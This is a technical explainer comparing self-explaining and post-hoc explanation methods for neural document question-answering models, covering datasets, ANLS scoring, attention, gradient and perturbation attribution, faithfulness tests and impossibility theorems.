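# Self-explaining neural networks and post-hoc explanation: confining a model's answers to visible evidence

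## What separates a model that explains itself from one explained afterwards?

A neural network is a long chain of numerical functions whose settings are learned from examples. Nobody writes its rules down, so its answers can be accurate but hard to explain. Researchers try to recover the reasons for an answer in a form people can follow, and they take two broad approaches. Post-hoc explanation leaves the trained network unchanged and computes an explanation afterwards. A self-explaining model is built to produce the explanation as a step in reaching its answer.

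Both approaches address the practical worry that a model can be highly accurate for bad reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes neural networks that were much better than older methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. But in the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often, because hospitals knew they were in greater danger and treated them sooner. A network that relied on this pattern would rank some of the most endangered patients among the safest, and its test score would not reveal the problem.

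Documents make it easy to compare the two approaches because anyone can check the explanation against the page. Suppose a company gives a model a scanned invoice and asks it "What is the total amount?", and the model returns a figure. The company can get an explanation of that figure in three ways.

The model can answer from the whole page, as it would if nobody wanted an explanation. A separate method then estimates which parts of the page mattered and shows them in a heatmap, such as one with a bright patch over the bottom right corner.

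Alternatively, the model answers from the whole page and also outputs a region, typically as the coordinates of a box. The box is only a second output, so it may not show where the answer came from, though it seems a more direct account because the same model produces both. For example, the model could take its figure from a subtotal halfway up the page and still draw the box around the total.

In the remaining design, one part of the model, the locator, picks a region of the page before the model has any answer. The system blanks out or cuts away the rest, and another part, the reader, produces the answer from what is left. If the locator picks the line with the invoice date, the reader can't find the total, and anyone who looks at the region can see what went wrong.

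### Inside a document reader

The model that reads the page usually has two parts, an image encoder and a text decoder. The encoder divides the page into a grid of small rectangular patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a patch embedding. Its layers then mix information between patches, so the embedding of a patch containing a number can also encode that the word "Total" is to its left. The decoder takes these embeddings and writes the answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. Some systems first run optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the image of the text into machine-readable words, and feed those words in as well. Others use only the pixels.

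An embedding from the bottom right corner of a page already holds traces of the rest of the page, so a decoder that receives only the embeddings from that corner may still get information from elsewhere. Returning to the pixels and encoding only the evidence region prevents this. The model in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) encodes the full page once and predicts a box around the answer. It then crops or masks the image to that box and runs the encoder again on the result. The decoder gets only the second set of embeddings, so no pixel from outside the box reaches it.

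Definitions in the literature are looser than this. Camburu defines post-hoc methods as stand-alone methods for a model that is already trained and fixed, so they cannot change its predictions. Her self-explanatory models have a built-in module that generates explanations. Training usually adjusts this module and the predictor together, so including the module affects the model's answers, for better or worse. She cites a sentiment model that lost no accuracy with such a module and a question-answering model that improved.

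Her definition would include a model that answers from the whole page and names a box, and also a model that writes a sentence to justify its answer. The narrower condition that matters for the invoice is that the prediction must depend on the explanation. Indrehus and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare earlier systems for photographs. Several of these systems output boxes that a person can check, but in some the coordinates are a by-product of generating text and don't limit what the answer can draw on.

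### The task and its two datasets

Document question answering means answering a written question from the image of a page. The standard dataset, DocVQA (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020), has 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images from an online library of documents from the tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical industries. Most of the pages date from 1960 to 2000. They include typed letters, printed tables, handwriting and forms, and average about 183 words or other text tokens each. A typical question asks for a date, a title, a name or a total.

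Mathew and colleagues told the people who wrote the questions to copy each answer verbatim from the page. This makes evidence regions workable on this dataset, because an answer printed on the page has a location that a model can mark. They work less well for questions such as "How many boxed illustrations are there?", which the dataset also includes. Even a printed answer may match text in several places. The most common answer in the dataset is "2", which, as the paper notes, also appears inside "2020", so a model could answer correctly but draw its box around the wrong "2".

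The second dataset, PFL-DocVQA, is closer to the opening example. Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*, built it from invoices. It has 336,842 question-answer pairs on 117,661 pages from 6,574 providers. PFL stands for private federated learning, a way of training one model across several organisations without pooling their documents. They started with labelled fields, such as the provider's name and its value on the page, and turned each into a question using templates that a language model had helped to rephrase.

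This makes PFL-DocVQA much larger and much more uniform than DocVQA. It also seems easier. In *DocVXQA*, Souibgui, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the same type of unrestricted model on both and got 56% of answers exactly right on DocVQA and 80% on PFL-DocVQA. A result on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of a result on the other.

Neither dataset came with hand-drawn boxes marking where each answer appears. Researchers who want to train a locator have to derive the boxes, usually by searching the OCR output for the answer string.

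### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. People can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, and they can easily mistake it for faithfulness.

An experiment by Tito and colleagues suggests that a model's answer can come from memory rather than from the page. They trained a model on invoices, then asked it for the provider's name on pages where they had blurred the name in the image and deleted it from the OCR text. The model still gave the exact name on 3.55% of 1,333 invoices from providers in the training data, compared with 0.17% for providers that were not. When asked for email addresses, it succeeded on 13.09% of 133 invoices from familiar providers. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues that the deletion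 missed, such as a web address containing the provider's name. But such clues would also help with unfamiliar providers, where the model almost always failed, so memory better explains most of the gap. For five of the 340 familiar providers in the test, the model recovered the name on every document.

Suppose a heatmap of an ordinary, unblurred invoice from one of those five providers has a bright spot on the printed name. The spot may mark where the answer appears rather than where the model got it, because the model can produce that name even when the print is gone, using whatever else on the page identifies the provider. The overall rates are low, and presumably the model does read the name on most invoices. But the heatmap looks the same either way, and telling the cases apart takes an intervention on the page, such as blurring the name.

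The opposite failure is an explanation that is faithful but of little use. Camburu gives the extreme example of explaining a prediction by writing out the full chain of functions that the network applied, which would be perfectly accurate but help no one. Explanations that highlight a region of the page can fail in the same way. When Souibgui and colleagues trained a model to hide parts of the page and rewarded it only for still answering correctly, it learned to keep the entire page visible. This accurately showed what the reader received, but not which parts of the page the answer depended on.

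In a stranger case from Indrehus and colleagues, their model was asked "What is the total bill amount?" and selected a region with no readable text. It answered "$1,000.00", but the correct answer was 262.05. The box is faithful in the sense that the reader had no other pixels to use, but it does not explain why the answer was a thousand dollars. The amount must have come from patterns the reader learned in training, together with the wording of the question. Indrehus and colleagues rightly point out that a user can at least see which region the model selected. When that region is empty, the user has good reason to doubt the answer.

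A box can contain the right answer and still show too little for a person to check it. Souibgui and colleagues asked a model "What is the total amount?" about a page where the right answer was "$180,000". They drew heatmaps with several methods, hid everything outside the highlighted parts, and ran the model again. It gave the right answer for every method but one. They warn against concluding much from this, because if only one number is left on the page, the model will answer with that number. Someone who sees only "$180,000" in a box knows what the model read but can't tell whether it is the total or the deposit.

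### Scoring an answer

Exact-match accuracy, the stricter of the two usual scores, is the share of questions for which the model's answer is identical to one of the accepted answers. Volunteers recruited by Mathew and colleagues reached 94.36% on the DocVQA test questions.

Exact matching treats a slip in one character like a completely wrong answer. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, wanted to separate mistakes in reading characters from mistakes in choosing the text, and proposed average normalized Levenshtein similarity, or ANLS. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a normalized distance, NL, between 0 and 1. For N questions, where $o_i$ is the model's answer to question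 $i$ and $a_{ij}$ are the accepted answers,

$$\text{ANLS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, s(a_{ij}, o_i), \qquad s(a,o) = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{NL}(a,o) & \text{if } \text{NL}(a,o) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cut-off is 0.5 because, Biten and colleagues reason, a model that gets half or more of the characters wrong has probably picked the wrong piece of text and should score zero. *InfographicVQA* (2021) specifies that both strings are put into lower case before the comparison. *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese infographics, still uses the same formula and cut-off.

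This scoring works well for names and titles. One system that Biten and colleagues tested read the brand name "bongard" as "zbongard". That is one edit in eight characters, so the answer scores 0.875, which most people would call about right.

With numbers, ANLS hardly distinguishes a harmless difference in format from an error that changes the amount. Indrehus and colleagues show a page on which the question is the expenses for publications in 1987. The model found the correct spot but answered "10,646" instead of "10,596". Two of the six characters differ, so NL is 2/6 and the score is 0.67, even though the amount is wrong. One wrong digit in the same figure would score 0.83, while the right amount with an extra dollar sign, "$262.05" for "262.05", scores 0.86.

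A model that often misreads single digits can have a respectable ANLS and still be useless for bookkeeping. Tito and colleagues report an ANLS of 90.91 out of 100 for their best invoice model, with 81.80% of answers exactly right. Part of that gap comes from formatting and part from wrong answers, but the two averages aren't enough to work out how much comes from each. Accuracy is the safer measure for invoices, though it also rejects correct answers that have a stray dollar sign.

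In the "10,646" case, the box was in the right place, so a person who checks it immediately finds the correct number and knows that the model misread it. A heatmap over the same spot might prompt the same check, but the person still wouldn't know whether the model had taken its answer from there.

The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on how many answers the hard restriction loses when the locator misses the evidence or cuts off needed context, and how much computing the second pass through the encoder adds. It also depends on what the restriction guarantees, given that the reader can still use what it memorized from the training data and the locator's own choice remains unexplained.

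## How are explanations drawn from a finished model, and how are they tested?

Most post-hoc methods produce a heatmap that gives each patch of the page a relevance score. A method can get these scores by reading numbers the model already computes, taking derivatives of the answer's score, or changing the page and running the model again. The computation these methods need is easiest to compare by counting model runs, each of which passes one version of the page through the network.

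### Attention maps and rollout

Nearly all current document readers are transformers, networks in which image patches and pieces of text (both called tokens) exchange information through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, write these weights as

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

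where $Q$ and $K$ hold two learned projections of the tokens, $d_k$ is the length of each projection, and the softmax makes every row positive with a sum of 1. When the model is about to write the first piece of "$180,000", one row of $A$ contains a weight for every patch of the page. Averaging that row over the heads gives a raw attention map. It costs only the run that produced the answer.

The map works as an explanation only if patches with large weights contributed a lot, and they may not have. A weight measures only how much a head drew from a position, and later layers may discard what it drew. Some tokens, known as sinks, attract a lot of attention whatever the question is. Mixing between patches also makes it less clear what a weight on any one of them means.

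Attention rollout tries to correct for this mixing. For each layer $\ell$ it averages the heads into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ and adds the identity matrix $I$, because each token also carries its old contents forward. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}.$$

Rollout also needs only one run. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), which introduced it, puts the extra arithmetic on the order of $d \cdot n^2$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. Rollout relies on the strong assumption, described in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), that tokens combine linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. It also ignores which output it is meant to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*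 (2026) notes for classifiers. If the total and the subtotal are both likely answers, they get the same map. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text and got large false highlights on the last two image patches.

Newer experiments show that models use the image regions they attend to, but that attention is not a dependable guide to whether an answer is right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, studied three open vision-language models, which take in images and text and generate text. How sharply the attention was concentrated had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (0.001 over 3,090 cases). Yet hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so the models did need the information in those patches. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deep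 layers often focus on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. Someone checking an invoice therefore can't tell from a bright patch over the total whether the model read it correctly.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The derivative of an answer's score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for all pixels. The method assumes that the effects of tiny changes are informative about the effects of large ones, which is doubtful when the question is what would happen if a number were missing from the image.

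Raw gradient maps look grainy. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace the grain to ReLU, a component of many image networks that gives their response sharp bends. When the team trained networks with a smoothed version of ReLU, the gradient maps became smoother too.

Grad-CAM, a method from 2017, avoids the grain by working on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of coarse maps $A^k$, one for each learned feature $k$ (these are activations, unrelated to the attention weights above). Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions of each map to get a weight, sums the weighted maps, and keeps only positive values:

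$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

This requires one forward run and a partial backward pass. It assumes that a feature should have the same weight everywhere on the page, and that a position in the late layer still corresponds to the same place on the page. The second assumption is a reasonable approximation for older convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels step by step, but less so for transformers, whose layers mix information across the whole page.

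Mehrpanah and colleagues regard both Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, as explanations of a smoother version of the network. They call the difference between that version's explanation and the original network's the "explanation gap". Smoothing can therefore make a heatmap more pleasant to look at but less faithful to the original network.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline image $b$, often a black one, to the real image $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

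$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $f$ is the model's output. The scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(b)$. In practice, a few dozen steps approximate the integral, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

### Hiding parts of the page

Occlusion covers one cell of a grid at a time and records how far the answer's score falls: $s_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the page without cell $i$. An 8-by-8 grid takes 65 runs, one for each cell and one for the intact page. Occlusion assumes that covering an important cell by itself will lower the score. Suppose an invoice prints the total at the top and the bottom. Covering either copy leaves the answer's score unchanged, so both copies get $s_i = 0$.

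Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a team, deal with this by considering every combination of cells. With $N$ the set of all $n$ cells and $f(S)$ the score when only the cells in $S$ are visible,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

If the total appears twice and the model answers correctly whenever it can see at least one copy, each copy gets half the credit. An exact calculation has too many combinations to test, since 64 cells have $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion. SHAP, the usual implementation, therefore estimates the values from a sample of them.

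LIME also hides random combinations of cells, but fits a simple linear model to the results. Write $z$ for a list of zeros and ones that marks which cells are visible, $x_z$ for the page with only those cells, and $\pi(z)$ for a weight that favours versions close to the original. LIME then chooses the cell scores $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\bigl(f(x_z) - w_0 - w\cdot z\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

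The last term keeps the scores small. LIME assumes that cells contribute roughly independently near the original page, which the doubled total violates. LIME runs the model once for each sampled version. According to *AtMan*, LIME and SHAP took several hundred thousand runs on large language models, which made them impractical. RISE, which averages the results of random masks, takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs per map, according to *AnswerMap* (2026).

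These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Camburu argues that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of input features, and that common methods target different kinds. For the doubled total, Shapley values split the credit equally between the two copies, while a method that looks for the smallest set of cells sufficient for the answer returns only one of them.

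### When the answer is a sequence

Many of these methods date from work on classifiers, which produce one score for each of a fixed list of classes. A document reader writes a sequence instead. For a page $x$ and a question $q$, the probability of the whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}).$$

A method must therefore explain either one piece of the answer or the whole answer. Once the model has written "180", the comma that follows may depend more on the text so far than on the page. Averaging over all pieces understates the page's influence on the pieces for which it mattered.

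Wahba and colleagues compute a separate map for each word. For each attention head, they estimate how much the word's score would fall if that head could not attend to the image, and they build the map only from the heads with the largest effect. For the word "sheep" in one caption, their method kept 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. They also found that evidence for a word can appear in the map for an earlier one. In the phrase "a horse", the map for "a" already highlights the horse. Someone who looks only at the map for the digits of an amount might therefore miss evidence that the model used when producing the currency sign.

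The problem grows when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the page then influences the answer mostly through that reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the important clue is an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches when the researchers measured only its direct influence on the answer. It rose to 51st when they followed the strongest path through the reasoning, and to 2nd when they added up all paths.

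To add up the paths, they put the direct influence of each token on each later token into a matrix $W$. Its powers $W^2, W^3, \dots$ then contain the paths of two steps, three steps and so on. Because tokens only influence later ones, the sum ends after finitely many terms and has an exact form, with $\gamma$ controlling how much long paths count:

$$R = \sum_{\tau \ge 1} \gamma^{\tau}W^{\tau} = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I.$$

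Text tokens also tend to rank above image patches. When a model correctly counted two dogs, the top ten tokens under two earlier methods included option letters and punctuation but no image patch. Yuan and colleagues correct this with a Shapley calculation that has two players, the image and the text. If $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ are the drops in the answer's log-probability after blanking the image, the text, and both, the image's share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$, which takes only four runs to compute.

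*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) searches for the regions that best support the chosen words, adding one region at a time, without using the model's internals. With 64 regions, the search must score 2,080 candidate sets, so it suits a few important answers rather than every invoice.

Methods that use a model's internals depend on its architecture. Some recent models feed the image in at several layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured an object at only some of these entry points and asked the model for its colour. In DeepStack, recolouring the object at the later entry points changed 63% of answers, while recolouring it at the main one changed 5%. In two versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring it at the main entry point changed 65 to 74% of answers, and recolouring it at the later ones changed none. A method that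 tracks the image only from the main entry point could therefore miss most of the evidence in DeepStack but almost none in Qwen3-VL.

### AnswerMap and MultAttnAttrib

AnswerMap makes perturbation take fewer model runs by testing strips of the image. It cuts the image into $K$ rows and $K$ columns, gives the model each strip alone, and prompts it to answer whether the target is present. The probability of "yes" is the strip's score, and each cell's score is the product of its row's and column's scores, $M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$. An 8-by-8 map takes 16 runs.

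*AnswerMap* evaluates such maps in two ways. The agreement test compares the map with the spot the model points to when separately asked to locate the object. The score is how often the map ranks that spot above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. For questions the model answered correctly, the deletion test greys out the eight highest-scoring cells and counts how many answers change. The figures below are for a small version of Qwen3-VL. The deletion figures come from questions about text in photographs, the closest of the study's tasks to reading a document.

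| Method | Runs per map | Seconds per map | Agreement | Correct answers changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 1 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 18.8% |
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 9.5% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.18 | 0.66 | 36.8% |
| Occlusion | 65 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 48.8% |
| AnswerMap | 16 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 53.4% |
| Random map or region | – | – | 0.49 | 8.2% |

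Rollout barely beats a random region, and raw attention does only somewhat better. This table overstates AnswerMap's advantage over occlusion. On three other models, the two methods' deletion results are within one percentage point of each other (50.4% against 50.0% in one case), so AnswerMap's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. Agreement with the model's pointing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the pointing is only a second output.

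Deleting the highlighted region left nearly half of the correct answers unchanged. This is partly because the model could answer some questions without seeing the image, and deletion changed only 22% of those answers. The strips can also cause the map to highlight areas that contain no match. If an invoice has matching amounts at the top left and bottom right, the map will also highlight the top right and bottom left, because their rows and columns both contain a match.

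Every extra run takes more computation when documents are long. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *MULTATTNATTRIB*, return to attention but choose the heads by experiment. They ran a model on 90 labelled examples, then replaced the evidence in each with material of the same size from another document. Heads whose attention to that position fell sharply must have been responding to the content, and the method keeps the best eight of 1,536. After this setup, the method scores passages and images in a single run and cites those above a threshold.

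Tran and colleagues tested this on 608 questions about long PDF files, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed evidence and false citations. The method scored 0.60 on text evidence, 0.78 on images and 0.58 on evidence that combined the two. Asking the same model to cite its sources scored lower on all three, with the largest gap on images, where it reached at most 0.62. A rival citation method scored higher on text (0.76) but lower on images (0.60). The method's single run took 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 for asking the model directly.

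These scores measure whether the method finds the evidence that supports a given answer, but they do not measure faithfulness, because the benchmark supplies the answer and the model may never have produced it. Tran and colleagues say that the method does not fully explain how the model generates answers. The method also treats each image as one unit, so for an invoice scanned as a single picture, it could cite only the whole page.

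### Keeping, removing and randomising

Faithfulness tests compare the model's behaviour on the original page and on altered versions. For an answer $y$ and an evidence region $M$, let $x_M$ be the page with only the region left and $x_{\setminus M}$ the page with the region removed. Then

$$\text{Suff}(M) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_M), \qquad \text{Nec}(M) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus M}).$$

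A sufficient region has a Suff near zero, since the model still gives its answer when it sees only that region. A necessary region has a large Nec. When the total appears twice on the page, either copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary. The entire page passes both tests, so the scores mean little unless the region's size is limited.

Tests that hide parts of an image also need a comparison with random regions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) hid the parts of the image that received the most attention from one component of its model. Accuracy fell by 47.3 points, compared with 6.1 points when random parts of equal size were hidden. Attention did identify what this model needed, so its poor results elsewhere don't show that every attention map is unreliable.

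Deletion and insertion curves avoid having to choose one region size. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, in growing fractions $b$ of the image. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Wahba and colleagues measure the damage to an answer of $T$ tokens as

$$\delta(b) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x_b, y_{<t})}$$

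and report the area under this curve as $b$ goes from 0 to 0.9. A good map has a large area for deletion and a small one for insertion. Yuan and colleagues plot the answer's likelihood instead of the damage, which reverses both directions, so readers have to check the convention before comparing papers. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales the log-likelihood so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact one scores 1, which makes different answers easier to compare.

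Newer methods score better on these measures. On photograph questions with Qwen3-VL, Wahba and colleagues report deletion areas of 0.92 for their method, 0.80 for raw attention and 0.75 for Grad-CAM. Across six models and four datasets, their method outperformed both of the newest alternatives in 40 of 48 comparisons. Yuan and colleagues improved on the best earlier methods by 7.1% for insertion and 18.0% for deletion when they ranked image and text together. But these scores only compare methods with each other, and a map that ranks pixels better than others can still miss much of what the model used.

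A different check alters the model and leaves the page alone. The tester replaces some or all of the learned weights $\theta$ with random numbers $\theta'$ and computes the heatmap again. If $E$ is the explanation method and sim a measure of similarity such as rank correlation, then

$$\text{sim}\bigl(E(f_{\theta}, x),\ E(f_{\theta'}, x)\bigr)$$

should be low, because the randomised network no longer knows how to do the task. Adebayo and colleagues ran this check on image classifiers in 2018. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but the maps of one popular method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Such a method acts much like an edge detector. On a document it would trace the printed text whatever the model had learned, and look convincing. Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the weights, so it can rule a method out but not vouch for it.

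### Blanked pages are unlike the training data

Covering the total on a page with a grey rectangle removes the total but also adds the rectangle. If the model never saw such rectangles in training, its answer may change because of the rectangle. A large Nec could therefore reflect either the missing total or the rectangle. Insertion has the same problem, since most of the images it uses are nearly blank.

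*AttributionLab* (2023) demonstrated the problem using networks whose correct explanations were known in advance. Insertion and deletion scores did not rank the explanation methods reliably when the networks had not seen altered images in training. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows that the reverse error is also possible. An altered image can lead to the same output by a different internal route, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model is still using the same evidence.

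One remedy is to retrain the model on altered images so that gaps are normal for it. In the ROAR test (remove and retrain), researchers delete the top-scoring share of every training image, train a new model on the result, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on images with random deletions. The KAR test (keep and retrain) leaves only the top-scoring share. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes retraining as one of the more defensible criteria, but each method needs a full training run at each deletion level. Testing five methods at five levels, plus the random comparison, would take 30 trained models.

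The bigger objection is that retraining tests a different model. If the original model read the total at the bottom of the page and a heatmap correctly highlighted it, a model retrained with that total removed could learn to read the copy at the top. Its accuracy would stay high, so the correct heatmap would look wrong. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports that retraining results conflict with the theory behind well-founded explanation methods, and attributes this to distortion in the test.

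Transformers can avoid the need for retraining because they can process an image with some patches left out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) trained two image classifiers with half of the patches removed and compared each with its ordinary version. Retraining made a difference for the convolutional network, whose missing patches were blacked out, but was unnecessary for the transformer. Leaving patches out works only if they are removed before the encoder mixes their contents.

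For documents, the most natural remedy is to replace evidence instead of blanking it. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) does this for language models, with edits that keep the text within the range of what the model normally receives. Tran and colleagues likewise swap passages, and Du and colleagues recolour objects. On an invoice, a tester could change the printed total from "$180,000" to "$210,000" in the same typeface. If the answer changes to the new figure, the model is using the text in that spot, and an unusual-looking page can't explain the change.

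Masking random regions and varying the fill also help to separate the two effects. In *AnswerMap*, blurring the region changed 54.0% of answers and greying it out changed 53.4%, while greying out a random region changed 8.2%. Strange-looking patches therefore explain only a small part of that result. They are less of a problem for a model trained throughout on masked or cropped pages, such as the reader in a hard restriction.

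### What the impossibility theorems establish

Better tests cannot rescue a method whose scores lack the information that the user wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs:

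$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)],$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the distribution of baselines. A linear method, in their sense, treats a model that merely adds up separate functions of each feature as if each function stood alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their users often count this in their favour.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and has only the attribution scores to go on. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of a correct verdict for models that rise, and the sensitivity the same for models that fall. The theorem says that

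$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin and ignoring the scores.

Two models can have the same attribution score at an input $x$ even though one rises near $x$ and the other falls. For a model with a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The two models can have the same value at $x$, and changing their curves far from $x$ can make their averages over the baselines equal, so their scores match. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

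The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, that some baselines lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models includes the bent curves. Ordinary neural networks meet these conditions. So we cannot conclude from a score of zero that the model ignores a feature, or from a positive score that increasing the feature would raise the output.

The theorem applies only to heatmap methods that have both properties. It doesn't cover occlusion or raw attention, though these may also fail. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient answers the question for sufficiently small changes. The theorem also describes the worst case, and real trained networks might behave better.

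To find out, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all tests. Simpler methods did better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. But the images were small, and the task was to predict the effect of changing single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. The experiment doesn't settle whether these methods can answer a much coarser question, such as whether a model read one line of an invoice.

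*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a second impossibility result, showing that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. It also proves that scoring features in groups can succeed. This favours explanations that treat a word or a line of print as one unit.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to define the question precisely and then query the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which small changes to ten pixels of a watermark affect the output, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but a question about one particular edit, such as replacing the total on an invoice, needs only one extra run.

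### The case for explaining afterwards

A company that already has a good invoice reader can add heatmaps without retraining it or losing accuracy, and can switch to a better explanation method later. Some methods don't need access to the model's internals. *AnswerMap* ran on GPT-6-sol through OpenAI's public interface, using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The explanations can also be checked. If a heatmap highlights the total, anyone who can run the model can change that figure and see whether the answer changes too. This gives direct evidence of how the model behaves on that page, even if the heatmap came from a method with no guarantees. It could also reveal an answer that came from memory, like the provider names that Tito and colleagues' model produced after they blurred the print.

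A benchmark score cannot replace this check because it gives the share of heatmaps that fail but doesn't show which ones. A company that relies on post-hoc explanations for important payments should therefore budget for at least one more run per answer, and for a person to decide what to change.

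## In what ways can an explanation be built into a network?

A built-in explanation needs no extra runs, because the model has to compute it to produce its answer. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish such designs from post-hoc methods by whether changing the explanatory part directly changes the output. A model that answers from the whole invoice and also draws a box around its supposed evidence fails this test, because moving the box does not change its answer.

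An explanation can be built into a network by making the prediction go through a weighted sum of learned concepts, a layer of named concepts, a comparison with stored examples, or a selected piece of the input.

### A weighted sum of learned concepts

Linear models are easy to explain, because each input has a fixed weight and the output is the sum of the inputs times their weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the sum but let the weights change from one input to the next. Their design, known as SENN, computes

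$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in the input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept for this particular input. Neural networks compute both. The explanation is the list of concepts with their strengths and weights.

Suppose such a model classifies a scanned page as an invoice or not. It detects a table of amounts (strength 0.9, weight 2), a signature (strength 0.2, weight −0.5) and a greeting (strength 0.1, weight −3). The score is 1.8 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.4, and a positive score means "invoice". A user can see that the table determined the answer. Setting its weight to zero lowers the score to −0.4 and reverses the answer.

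The formula alone guarantees very little. A network could hold one concept at 1 for every page and let the weight do all the work, and the "explanation" would then be an ordinary opaque network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability penalty during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \bigl\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_x^h(x) \bigr\rVert .$$

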